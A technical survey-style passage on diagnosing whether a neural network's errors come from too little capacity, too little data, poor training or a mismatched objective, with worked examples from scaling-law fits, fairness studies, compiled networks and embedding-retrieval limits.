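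The size of each problem is its "room for improvement", the fall in validation error from changing one setting and leaving the others alone. For a network with p weights, n training examples and batch size t, the room for improvement in size is

RFI(size) = E(p, n, t) − min E(q, n, t),

where E is validation error and the minimum covers every size q from p up to the largest allowed. Suppose a network has an error of 24%, the best larger network would reach 15%, and the best change of batch size would reach 20%. The room for improvement is 9 points for size and 4 for the optimiser, so size is the more serious problem. This is a practical definition, but it differs from approximation error. A larger network may also do better because it is easier to train.

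Calculating these quantities takes many training runs. MD tree is designed to predict which is larger from the trained network's training error and three properties of its loss landscape.

- **Sharpness** is how steeply the training loss curves upwards around the final weights. The researchers measured it with the sum of the curvatures in all directions, called the Hessian trace.
- **Connectivity** compares two networks trained with the same settings from different random seeds. An algorithm searches for a curved path between their weights along which training error stays low. A high barrier on the best path means poor connectivity.
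- **Similarity** measures how alike the outputs of two such networks are on the same inputs.

The tree first divides networks by training error, then by connectivity, and finally by sharpness or similarity. The researchers fixed this order in advance and fitted only the thresholds, using networks whose main problem they already knew.

Their collection combined 13 widths of the image classifier ResNet-18 with 13 batch sizes and 10 amounts of CIFAR-10 data, for a total of 1,690 configurations. They trained five copies of each. The test collection used the same grid, but with noise in 10% of the training labels. "Dataset transfer" in the results therefore means moving from clean to noisy labels on the same images.

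| Question | Networks used to fit the thresholds | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the batch size too large or too small? | 96 from the clean collection | 87.7% |
| Is the batch size too large or too small? | Only those with fewer than 0.01 million weights | 82.56% |
| Is size or batch size the bigger problem? | 160 from the clean collection | 74.11% |
| Is size or batch size the bigger problem? | Only those trained on at most 5,000 images | 78.17% |

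The 87.7% and 82.56% accuracies both concern batch size. The first was 14.88 points higher than that of a decision tree using training and validation results. The second is impressive because the test networks had up to 44.66 million weights, thousands of times more than the networks used to set the thresholds. On the question that matters for capacity, accuracy never exceeded 79.56%, so at least one diagnosis in five was wrong. The method based on training and validation results scored 55.8%, which was 18.31 points below the 74.11% and little better than a coin toss.

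Two of the networks, both clearly underfitted, show what the extra measurements can add. The first, with a training error of 17.68% and a validation error of 28.00%, had poor connectivity and more to gain from a larger size. The second, with a validation error of 24.19%, had good connectivity and more to gain from a different batch size.

Measuring connectivity or similarity requires a second trained copy of the network, although Zhou and colleagues describe the method as diagnosis without retraining. Finding the path between two copies also took 50 passes through the training data. An evaluator with a single set of weights can measure only sharpness and training error, not the property that distinguished those two networks.

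### How far these results carry

The 7-billion-weight version of OLMo-2, which is small for a current language model, has about 157 times as many weights as an image classifier with 44.66 million. Later work has tested the components of MD tree on other networks more than it has tested the tree itself.

Kalra and colleagues showed that sharpness can at least be measured at this larger scale. Most earlier studies had stopped at around 10 million weights because the usual calculation takes so much compute. Their method takes less. It finds the smallest step in the direction of training that raises the loss, usually in five or six forward passes. A shorter step means a sharper landscape. They used the method to follow OLMo-2 through training, but did not test whether it could identify a model that was too small.

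Sharpness can also be misleading. In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights into a unit by 10 and dividing those out of it by 10 changes the curvature but not the outputs. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) therefore uses measures that adjust for the size of the weights. Wang and colleagues found a different problem in networks for physical equations. Some became sharper as their training loss fell towards zero, while others stalled in flat regions where the loss was still high. Using a sharpness threshold learned from image classifiers could lead to a wrong diagnosis in both cases.

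A diagnostic method's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers test it. Jahan (2026), in *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, planted known faults in 38 real programs and trained a classifier to identify four types of fault from the training logs. Its accuracy, averaged over the fault types, was 46.9% when the test included new runs of programs it had seen in training. On programs it had not seen, accuracy fell to 27.9%, with 25% expected by chance. The classifier had partly learned to recognise the programs. Jahan's method differs from MD tree, but this result is a good reason to distrust a diagnostic tool that nobody has tested on the kind of network in question.

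### Looking for the layer that is short of capacity

A network may have plenty of weights overall and too few units in one layer. Verbockhaven, Rudkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Growing Tiny Networks*, propose a way to find such a layer. During training, the standard algorithm for adjusting weights, backpropagation, already calculates how each layer's sums should change on each example to reduce the loss. The weights are shared between examples, however, so a change that helps one may harm another. The "lack of expressivity" of layer l is the distance between the changes wanted and the closest ones that a small adjustment of the weights can produce:

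Ψₗ = min (1/n) Σᵢ ‖vₗ(xᵢ) − gₗ(xᵢ)‖².

Here gₗ(xᵢ) is the change wanted on example i, vₗ(xᵢ) is the change produced, and the minimum covers all small adjustments.

In the stair light example, suppose the four switch positions are equally common and a linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero, so it gives "on" a probability of 50% in every position. Under the usual loss, the score should rise by 0.5 in the two "on" positions and fall by 0.5 in the two "off" positions. Any adjustment of the three weights that helps in some positions does equal harm in others, so the best adjustment is zero and Ψ is 0.25, the whole of the wanted change. Adding a hidden unit that outputs 1 when both switches are up and 0 otherwise lets the classifier change its score independently in each position, so Ψ falls to zero.

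Ψ covers only small changes from the current weights, so a high value doesn't prove that no other setting would work. The sample also needs to be large, because a layer with more inputs than there are examples can usually produce any set of changes, which makes Ψ trivially zero. Wrong labels are also a problem, because two identical inputs with different labels call for opposite changes, which no network could make.

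For diagnosis, the fall in Ψ when a layer gains units is therefore more useful than Ψ itself. Verbockhaven and colleagues derived a formula for the best units to add and the expected gain, and used it to grow a ResNet-18 from 1/64 of its normal width while training it on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes. After further training, the grown networks reached about 69% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for the narrow network without growth and 72.8% for a full-sized one trained normally. An earlier growth method reached at most 58.4%. The formula clearly finds useful units, but every network grew to the same final architecture, so the experiment did not test whether Ψ can identify which layer limits a finished model.

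### Why no test can detect all underfitting

Sehra, Flores and Montañez, in *Undecidability of Underfitting in Learning Algorithms*, prove that no test can work in every case. They measure in bits how much a learning algorithm A has transferred from a dataset d to a model g:

C(g, d) = log₂ [p(g | d) / p(g)],

where p(g | d) is the probability that A produces g from d, and p(g) is the probability that it produces g at all. The model underfits if this is less than the complexity of the dataset. The complexity is the length of the shortest program that gives the right label for every example, or the size of the uncompressed dataset if that is smaller.

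The proof relies on the halting problem, which no general procedure can solve: deciding, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Tossing a coin k times generates a dataset of one example. For any program M and input w, one can build a learning algorithm that first outputs the same constant model whatever the data. That model has received zero bits, so it underfits. The algorithm then runs M on w and, if M stops, outputs a model that memorises the example. Each of the 2ᵏ possible datasets leads to a different memorising model, so this model has received k bits, enough not to underfit. The algorithm therefore underfits forever exactly when M never stops. A test that could always detect permanent underfitting would solve the halting problem, so no such test exists.

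Practical tests are still possible because they address a narrower question than the proof does. The proof covers every possible learning algorithm and allows unlimited training time, whereas an evaluator has one architecture and a finite training run. Sehra and colleagues note that their result does not rule out detection for algorithms of fixed capacity. For the network with 13 weights of 16 bits each, a computer could in principle try all 2²⁰⁸ settings to see whether any of them fits the data, but the time required makes this impractical. A general-purpose detector, by contrast, must sometimes give a wrong answer, run forever, or be unable to accept some algorithms. Even a correct answer would not identify the cause of underfitting, because under this definition a model can underfit from insufficient training as well as insufficient capacity.

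## Training several models to separate size, data and objective

Training several networks can identify the cause of errors more directly than testing a single one. The evaluator changes the size, data or objective one at a time and sees which change lowers the error.

### Changing one factor at a time

Suppose users would reject 9.5% of a network's answers. The evaluator trains four variants of the network, each with one change. If a single factor caused most of the errors, the variants' error rates might look like this.

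| Change | Cause: too few weights | Cause: too little data | Cause: poor training settings | Cause: wrong objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four times the weights | 4% | 9% | 8% | 9.5% |
| Four times the data | 9% | 5% | 9% | 9.5% |
| Retuned training | 9% | 9% | 3% | 9.5% |
| Corrected objective | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 2% |

Extra weights help a little even when the training settings are at fault, because larger networks are often easier to train. Real failures also tend to have several causes, so how much each change helps matters more than whether it helps.

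Each variant needs its own search for good training settings, since a learning rate that suits a small network may be poor for a large one. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. For a model with 257 million weights, stronger weight decay and retuned training lowered the validation loss from 3.88 to 3.42. A well-tuned model with 1.4 billion weights reached about 3.35. Retuning therefore reduced the loss roughly six times as much as a fivefold increase in size did. An evaluator who compared the untuned small model with the tuned large one would have attributed the whole difference to size.

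If a comparison is meant to change only the amount of data, the new examples have to come from the same source as the old ones. Otherwise the mix of data changes too. A single pass over more data also updates the weights more times, so any gain may come from longer training. A control run that repeats the old data for the same number of steps separates the effect of more data from the effect of longer training.

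Comparing models of different sizes at equal compute changes two factors at once, size and the amount of training data. Training a language model takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens, so doubling the weights at fixed compute halves the tokens.

Evaluators should also train each variant from several random starting points, because two runs of the same design may differ by half a point or more. For a large language model, even one extra run at full size may cost too much, so developers train many small models and fit a formula to the models' losses.

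### Reading the fitted loss

The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 language models for their 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the average loss per token, where the loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N weights, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having only D tokens. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

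Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from a published graph and fitted the formula again. They obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, these constants give

A/N^α = 482.01 / (8 × 10⁹)^0.3478 ≈ 482.01 / 2,782 ≈ 0.173

B/D^β = 2085.43 / (1.5 × 10¹³)^0.3658 ≈ 2085.43 / 66,040 ≈ 0.032

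L ≈ 1.817 + 0.173 + 0.032 = 2.022.

Doubling the weights would lower the predicted loss by 0.037, and doubling the data would lower it by 0.007, so size looks like the main constraint. With only 160 billion tokens, the data term would be 0.166, nearly the same as the size term, and neither would be the main constraint.

These figures are uncertain. The original constants, before rounding, give almost the same size term, 0.178, but a data term of 0.072, more than twice as large. Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to a fitting procedure that stopped too early. The two fits also differ by 0.12 in E, about 70% of the size term. The fitted runs used at most 500 billion tokens, so the example extrapolates to 30 times as much data.

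### Why the size term is not pure approximation error

The 0.173 for the 8-billion-weight model may include optimisation error as well as approximation error, because the fit uses the losses that training reached, not the lowest losses the architecture allows. If small models are harder to optimise than large ones, some of their optimisation error ends up in the size term. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tried to limit this problem in *Skaling* by setting the learning rate and batch size separately for each combination of size and data.

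The size term can also be too small, because it only includes errors that shrink as N grows. If every model in the fit shares a limitation, the resulting error is counted in E. Trigram models of any size would fail to tell "She" from "He" in the earlier example, and the fit would treat this failure as irreducible. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that E is the hardest constant to estimate, since measuring it takes a large model, a lot of data and long training together.

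The fitted exponent α also depends on how N is defined. Some researchers include the embedding weights, which turn tokens into vectors, and others leave them out. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) cites a case in which including them raised α from 0.135 to 0.366. Doubling N reduces the size term by 9% with the lower exponent and by 22% with the higher one. N also usually grows together with depth and embedding dimension, so the size term doesn't show which of them was too small.

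### What newer fits change

The formula adds the size and data terms, so it predicts that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Several newer studies find otherwise. *Predictable Scale* (2025) proposed a law in which the effect of data depends on model size. Videau and colleagues use a simpler one with a single extra exponent, k:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

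When k = 1, this is the older formula. On their two main sets of training runs, k was between 0.31 and 0.45, so data helps larger models more. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports the same interaction. Xu and colleagues also found it with repeated data. Their own coupled formula predicted losses at a held-out data size with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the additive formula.

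When k is below 1, the loss above E can't be divided into a size part and a data part. Suppose k = 0.5, A/N^α = 0.03 and B/D^β = 0.01. The loss above E is then √(0.03 + 0.01) = 0.20. Unlimited weights alone would lower it to √0.01 = 0.10, and unlimited data alone would lower it to √0.03 ≈ 0.17. These gains are 0.10 and about 0.03, and the remaining 0.07 disappears only if both constraints are removed. An evaluator should add a run that increases both weights and data, and report the gain from each change instead of a percentage split.

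The additive formula was least accurate where size and data were most out of balance. The worked example is badly unbalanced, with 1,875 tokens per weight, compared with about 20 for the best use of compute under the refitted constants. In the example's favour, Videau and colleagues found k much closer to 1 for some runs, including the original Chinchilla runs.

A good fit to the existing runs doesn't determine the constants either. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published sets of runs, including the one from Besiroglu and colleagues, and searched for curves that fitted each set at least as well as the standard procedure's curve. For one target loss, these curves gave estimates of the required compute that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Some of this difference came from poor fitting, since the standard curves had errors 2% to 180% above the lowest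 possible. But on synthetic data, the predictions of two curves with errors within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of about 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei provide an algorithm that bounds the predictions of all near-optimal curves, and a forecast for an expensive training run should include this range.

### Separate comparisons for tasks and groups

Average loss can hide a complete failure at one skill. Suppose the skill affects one token in 10,000, and the model's loss on those tokens is 5 higher than it should be. The average rises by only 0.0005, far below the standard error of 0.03 that Besiroglu and colleagues give for E.

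*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes an idealised learner in which too little data or too small a network can cause such a failure. The learner can learn a task only after seeing enough relevant tokens. It allocates its weights to the learnable tasks, most frequent first, until none are left. If a task needs 10,000 relevant tokens and one token in a million is relevant, the learner needs 10 billion tokens. It therefore lacks data for the task if it is trained on 1 billion tokens. Training on 100 billion provides enough data, but a small network may have already used all its weights on more common tasks.

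*Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) found that the best balance between model size and amount of training data depends on the skill. The researchers trained models with 40 million to 8 billion weights at nine compute budgets and evaluated them on 19 datasets. Questions about facts favoured larger models, while code favoured more data. This difference remained when the researchers compared equal shares of relevant training data. However, increasing the share of code in the training data raised the best model size for code, so a per-task comparison has to keep the data mix fixed. At the smallest budget, the choice of validation text changed the estimated best size by more than 30%.

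For subgroups, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, suggest fitting a separate learning curve to each group:

error(n) = c·n^(−b) + d,

where n is the number of training examples from the group. The limit d combines the group's irreducible error with the error that comes from the choice of model. Two groups with the same error today can have very different limits, as in this invented example.

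| Examples from the group | Error in group X | Error in group Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 14.1% | 14.0% |
| 4,000 | 9.1% | 13.0% |
| 16,000 | 6.5% | 12.5% |
| Fitted limit | 4% | 12% |

Collecting more data would help group X but would do little for group Y. The evaluator then repeats the procedure with a larger network. Subtracting the larger network's limit from the smaller network's cancels the irreducible error. If group Y's limit falls from 12% to 5%, at least 7 points of the error came from using the smaller network. If it stays at 12%, the likelier explanations are wrong labels or inputs that lack information needed for the answer. Chen and colleagues warn that d is hard to estimate from small samples, so a difference of a point or two between limits means little.

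### When error rises and then falls again

As a network grows, its error on new inputs can fall, rise to a peak and then fall again. Researchers call this double descent. The peak is near the size at which the network can only just fit every training example. A network of that size has very few ways to fit them, so noise in the labels makes the function it learns highly irregular. A larger network can fit the same examples in many ways, and training tends to find a smoother function.

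| Relative size | Training error | Validation error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8% | 12% |
| 2 | 3% | 9% |
| 4 | 0% | 14% |
| 8 | 0% | 8% |

In this illustration, comparing only sizes 2 and 4 would suggest that the network was already too large, while comparing only sizes 4 and 8 would suggest that it was too small. But the networks of sizes 4 and 8 both fit the training data perfectly, so the improvement between them can't come from fitting it better. Adding data can also mislead, because it moves the peak to a larger size and can raise the error of a network that was just past it. The remedy is to train at least four or five sizes, look at training error as well, and retune the regularisation at each size, since retuning often flattens the peak.

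### Larger models and minority groups

Larger networks can also do worse on a rare group while doing better on average. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to tell whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. Few of the blond celebrities were men, so gender was a useful but unreliable shortcut. The training loss gave rare groups extra weight so that every group counted equally.

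The narrowest network was wrong on 12.4% of training examples and 25.6% of test examples in its worst group. Wide networks had enough capacity to fit every training example, but their worst-group test error exceeded 60%. Sagawa and colleagues explain that a wide network can rely on gender and memorise the few exceptions. The narrow network couldn't memorise them, and training gave extra weight to errors on rare groups, so it had to learn something closer to hair colour. In simulations, larger models did best on the worst group once the researchers balanced the groups or removed the misleading feature.

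Later results are mixed. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) found that under ordinary training, without the extra weights, larger models generally did not reduce accuracy on the worst group and sometimes improved it. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) found that larger pretrained models generally helped, but only with a suitable method of balancing the classes. On two datasets, showing the rarer class more often made worst-group accuracy collapse during long training, and on another, discarding examples of the common class lowered it.

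*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models that match images with text. In 26 comparisons where only the size differed, the larger model scored an average of 2.6 points higher on ImageNet. On a test with misleading backgrounds and objects, its worst-group accuracy was an average of 4.2 points lower. But worst-group accuracy rose in 12 of those comparisons and fell in 13, so the average is weak evidence that size itself does harm.

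Training on balanced groups can fail to show whether a model is relying on a shortcut. In the small test tasks of *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), balance was the worst setting for models above a certain capacity. With balanced groups, six of eight two-layer designs never learned the intended rule, and the best learned it in only 10% of runs. Strongly unbalanced data raised the success rate to between 77% and 93% on three of the four tasks. The proposed explanation is that a network quickly learns the examples that fit the shortcut, and the exceptions then dominate the training signal. An evaluator should therefore try several group ratios before ruling out a shortcut.

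### Sudden gains

Scores that stay flat across small models can rise abruptly in larger ones. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and only a completely correct answer earns credit. The expected score is then p²⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Score on the whole task |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Small models whose accuracy on each step rises from 60% to 80% would still score close to zero on the whole task. An evaluator might wrongly conclude that extra weights don't help and blame the objective. Scoring each step, or recording the probability of the right answer, would reveal the progress. Some jumps can remain even then. For example, the idealised learner in *Olmo Hybrid* gains nothing on a rare task until it has enough weights for all the more common ones, so no way of scoring that task would reveal the jump in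 advance. A lack of improvement among small models is therefore poor evidence that a much larger one will also fail.

### When more training makes the behaviour worse

If the training objective doesn't match the task, a larger model may get better at the objective but worse at the task. A fall in performance as models get larger is called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) described 11 tasks that showed it, collected through a public contest. One task was to write a well-known saying with a different last word, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder" because they had memorized the saying better and training had rewarded them for predicting the usual text.

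Wei and colleagues tested still larger models on the same 11 tasks. Performance kept getting worse on only four tasks and began to improve again on six. A decline over a limited range of sizes is therefore a reason to examine the objective, but it doesn't show that increasing size will never help.

Longer reasoning can have a similar effect. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues gave language models simple counting questions with irrelevant numbers added. Some models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, because they tried to use the irrelevant details. A longer chain of thought gives a model more steps of computation, so a shortage of steps probably did not cause these errors.

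In other cases, training improves the rewarded behaviour but stops the model from using a skill it still has. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built an example using a language model with 1 billion weights. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of the same school science questions. Then they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of two policies, or ways of responding. One, called Alice, answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B. The other, Bob, does the reverse. Each response starts with the policy's name to show which one the model is following. After fine-tuning, the model followed each about half the time.

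The researchers next rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to zero. The model now almost always began as Alice. It apparently hadn't improved at science, since the original model scored 0.65 before any of this training. In a preliminary test that sampled responses at random, accuracy on A doubled from 0.30 to 0.60, as expected if Alice went from giving half of the responses to giving all of them, with no improvement in accuracy.

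Accuracy on the untrained label also fell to zero in a model with 27 billion weights, so using a larger model did not solve the problem. Training on more data of a similar kind didn't solve it either. In a version with years as labels, training on questions marked 2025 and then on questions marked 2026 raised accuracy on each year in turn, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero.

Barzdukas and colleagues built the refusals in deliberately, so their experiment shows that such failures are possible but not that they are common. It also suggests an easy check for a model that fails on some questions, which is to present the same questions with the label or format used in training. If the model then succeeds, it had enough capacity to answer them.

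### From pattern to verdict

The table lists the likeliest cause of each pattern and a result that would overturn the verdict.

| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Result that would overturn it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More weights lower training and validation error, and more data does little | Too little capacity | The original network does as well after retuning or longer training |
| New data lowers validation error, and more weights do little | Too little data | Repeating the old data for the same number of steps gives the same gain |
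| More weights and more data each help a little, and both together help a lot | Size and data both limit the model | Retuning the original network gives most of the gain |
| The training loss falls with size and data, but the wanted behaviour doesn't improve | Wrong objective | A finer score shows steady progress, or a much larger model succeeds |
| Validation error rises with size | Overfitting to too little data | Error falls again at larger sizes, or the rise disappears with retuned regularisation |
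| Average error falls with size, but a rare group does worse | A shortcut in the training data | The group still does worse after the shortcut is removed |
| One group's error levels off as data grows | Too little capacity for that group | A larger network levels off at the same error |
| The model fails only under an unfamiliar label or format | Training selected a policy that doesn't cover it | The same questions also fail in the familiar format |

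## Telling "cannot represent" from "did not learn"

Failed training runs alone can't prove a capacity limit, no matter how many there are. Proving a limit requires showing that no setting of the weights solves the task, and each run ends at only one setting. Proving that a network can represent a solution is easier, because one setting that solves the task is enough.

The stair light illustrates the difference. If t is the number of switches that are up, the expression

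1 − 2·ReLU(t) + 4·ReLU(t − 1)

equals 1, −1 and 1 for t = 0, 1 and 2. A network with two hidden units can compute this and predict "on" whenever the result is negative, which is always right. But suppose training starts with weights of −1 and a constant of −0.5 in both hidden units. Both units then output zero in all four switch positions, and small changes to the weights into or out of them leave the loss unchanged. Training can adjust only the final constant, so the network ends up predicting "off" every time. It is right in 70% of cases, compared with 95% for the best linear classifier, even though its family contains a perfect solution.

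An evaluator can look for a solution that training did not find by writing the weights directly, starting training from a working solution, optimising on the test cases themselves, or supplying a correct intermediate result.

### Writing the weights directly

Neural compilation translates a computer program into network weights that compute exactly what the program does. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) applied it to graph attention networks, which keep a vector for every node of a graph and repeatedly update all the vectors at once, using information from neighbouring nodes. The compiled programs included breadth-first search, which explores a graph in order of distance from the start, and Bellman-Ford, which finds shortest paths. For Bellman-Ford, each node's vector stores the shortest distance found so far, whether the search has reached the node, and the node's identity,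 each in a fixed position.

A compiled network is right on 100% of inputs by construction, so if ordinary training of the same architecture gives a lower score, the trained network has not learned a solution that its architecture can represent. Saldyt and Kambhampati call this an expressivity–trainability gap. They found that networks learned breadth-first search more easily than depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before backing up. The length and complexity of the worked steps used in training did not explain the difference. Their preliminary explanation is that gradient descent, the usual training method, best learns algorithms that are largely parallel. Breadth-first search can process all nodes at the same distance together, while computer scientists believe that depth-first search is inherently sequential. Another possible reason is that depth-first search has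 to keep an exact record of the path back.

Compiling can also expose a weakness in the architecture. In the usual graph attention network, the length of an edge affects how much weight a node gives to a neighbour, but not the content the neighbour passes on. Bellman-Ford has to add edge lengths to a running total, so Saldyt and Kambhampati added layers that carry edge lengths into the node vectors. A compiled solution that uses these layers doesn't show whether the original design can do the task. The difficulty of compiling doesn't prove that it can't, since networks without the extra layers had learned Bellman-Ford effectively, perhaps by finishing the calculation in their output layers.

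The method requires a known algorithm, so it can't be used for tasks such as judging whether an essay is persuasive. The evaluator should also run the compiled weights in the number format the real network uses, because some solutions work only with unlimited precision.

### Starting from a working solution

Once an evaluator has a working solution, they can start training from it. The average gradient is zero at weights with the lowest possible loss, so training should stay close to them.

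| What happens to the solution | Likely meaning |
| --- | --- |
| It survives with a low loss | The family contains the solution, but ordinary training doesn't find it |
| It disappears while the training loss falls | Other weights do better on the training objective |
| It disappears while the training loss rises | The training steps are too large or too noisy |

In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) ran a version of this test on part of a network, using an invented task called the records game. Each board has four records, and each record places a mass in one of five slots. The total mass in slot 1 determines whether the board is low, neutral or high. A high board switches a hidden mode on, a low board switches it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. The network has to predict the probabilities that the next board will be low, neutral or high. When the mode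 is off, these are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. When it is on, the probabilities for low and high are swapped.

The small networks used a recurrent layer of 16 units to read the four records and another of 32 units to carry information from board to board. Full training runs used three random seeds and 20,000 updates each. Only 24,435 different sets of slot totals are possible, so Tsiokos could test every one.

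For the survival test, Tsiokos began with a component that computed all five totals exactly and continued training it on the prediction task. A single update made some totals wrong. The totals stayed exact when he stopped the prediction loss from changing the component. The component therefore had enough capacity for exact totals, but prediction training did not preserve them. One plausible reason is that the prediction depends only on whether slot 1 is low, neutral or high, so the loss does little to keep the totals exact. Tsiokos did not establish the mechanism.

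### Optimising on the test cases

Training directly on the test cases rules out too little data and unfamiliar inputs as explanations for failure. If the network then succeeds, its architecture and training procedure can at least produce the right answers for those cases. The network may have memorised them, as in the training-fit tests on random labels, so the score can't predict performance on new cases.

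A more extreme version removes most of the network. If an evaluator suspects that a vector passed between two stages is too short, they can discard the layers that compute it and optimise its entries directly for each input. No real network can do better than the best possible set of vectors. But the optimiser may fail to find that set, so failure doesn't prove that the vector is too short either.

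### Supplying a correct intermediate result

Many tasks have a natural intermediate result, such as the slot totals in the records game. Supplying it helps to locate an error.

With ordinary training, the networks in the records game had an average error below 3 × 10⁻⁴ bits, less than a thirtieth of the maximum allowed to pass. But on some specially constructed sequences of boards, their predicted probabilities were off by about 0.25, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. The correct predictions for the two modes differ by the same amount, so the error was as large as if the network had the mode wrong.

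Tsiokos then changed how the totals reached the prediction stage. He counted a board as misread if the network's predictions after it were closer to those for another category. Connecting a learned set of totals to the prediction stage cut misreads by a factor of 1.3 to 17. Supplying exact totals left 0 to 2 misreads when every possible total had its own input, but 10 to 317 when each total was given as a number. The prediction stage has to learn sharp cutoffs between neighbouring totals when it receives a number, but can learn a weight for each total when the inputs are separate. The separate inputs also add weights to the network, so this comparison changes the model family as well as the difficulty of learning.

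Some prediction failures remained even with exact totals, so the totals can't have been the only source of error. Tsiokos leaves these failures unexplained.

A network that succeeds when given an intermediate result may still be unable to compute that result itself. An evaluator can check by training the network to produce it. Bai, Pres and colleagues did this for products of two four-digit numbers in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025). Transformers with 2 to 12 layers, trained in the ordinary way to give the answer without written steps, got fewer than 1% of the products right. A two-layer transformer reached 100% when its training started with written steps and gradually removed them. Two layers were therefore enough, so the deeper networks did not fail for lack of layers.

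The middle digits of the product are the hardest to learn. The hundreds digit, for example, depends on three products of digit pairs and on everything carried from the right. Ordinary training settled on weights that missed these long-range connections. A two-layer transformer that was also trained to predict the running sum behind each digit reached 99% accuracy. An evaluator who had only tried larger networks would have seen no improvement from 2 to 12 layers and might have concluded that transformers can't multiply without writing out their steps.

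### A disputed case: one vector per text

Many search engines use an embedding model, a network that turns each document into a vector of d numbers. When a user enters a query, the model turns it into a vector too, and the engine returns the k documents whose vectors have the highest inner products with it. The earlier example of three tokens scored by −1, 0.5 and 2 was a case with d = 1 and k = 1, where the token scored by 0.5 could never come first. With more documents and more dimensions, there may still be sets of k documents that no query can retrieve together.

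Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, argue that this limit affects real search models. They consider n documents and vectors of length 1. For every set of k documents, they require a query that scores each of them at least 2γ higher than any other document. The number of dimensions must then satisfy

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

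where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n.

The proof counts how many query vectors fit into the space. For any two different sets of k documents, S and T, some document i is only in S and some document j is only in T. The query for S scores i at least 2γ above j, and the query for T scores j at least 2γ above i. Since two document vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, the two query vectors must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, the large ball has (1 + 1/γ)^d times the volume of a small one, so there can be at most that many queries. There must be C(n, k) of them, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

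Weller and colleagues use γ = 0.1, a score gap of 0.2, as a roughly typical value for real models. For a million documents, the bound is 12 dimensions when k = 2 and 3,296 when k = 1,000. Most large web search systems use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research models use about 4,096.

They also tested the limit by optimising vectors directly, without any text or network, so that every pair among n documents would be the top two results for some query. They added documents until the optimiser could no longer get every pair right, and called this point the critical n.

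| Dimensions | Critical n |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 14 |
| 10 | 36 |
| 20 | 120 |
| 45 | 626 |

A cubic curve fits these results closely. Extended to 4,096 dimensions, it gives a limit of about 250 million documents, which Weller and colleagues consider too few for web search. That is about 90 times the largest dimension tested, and the extrapolation assumes that the optimiser failed only when no solution existed.

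### How search models did on LIMIT

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short profiles, each listing things a person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes Quokkas?". Exactly two profiles answer each query. All the answers come from the same 46 profiles, which form 1,035 possible pairs, so the 1,000 queries cover nearly every pair.

| Model | Method | Share of relevant profiles in the top 100 |
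| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 Embedding | One vector per text | 4.8% |
| Gemini Embedding | One vector per text | 10.0% |
| Promptriever | One vector per text | 18.9% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | Several vectors per text | 54.8% |
| BM25 | Word matching | 93.6% |

Removing all but the 46 relevant profiles didn't solve the problem. The best single-vector model still placed only 54.3% of the relevant profiles in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, answered all 1,000 queries correctly when it received them together with the 46 profiles.

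The researchers then checked whether the models failed because the profiles were unfamiliar. They trained an embedding model on similar examples with different attributes, and at most 2.8% of the relevant profiles reached its top ten. When they trained it on the test queries themselves, the share rose to 99.8%. They concluded that the models failed because the task was intrinsically hard for single vectors, not because the profiles were unfamiliar.

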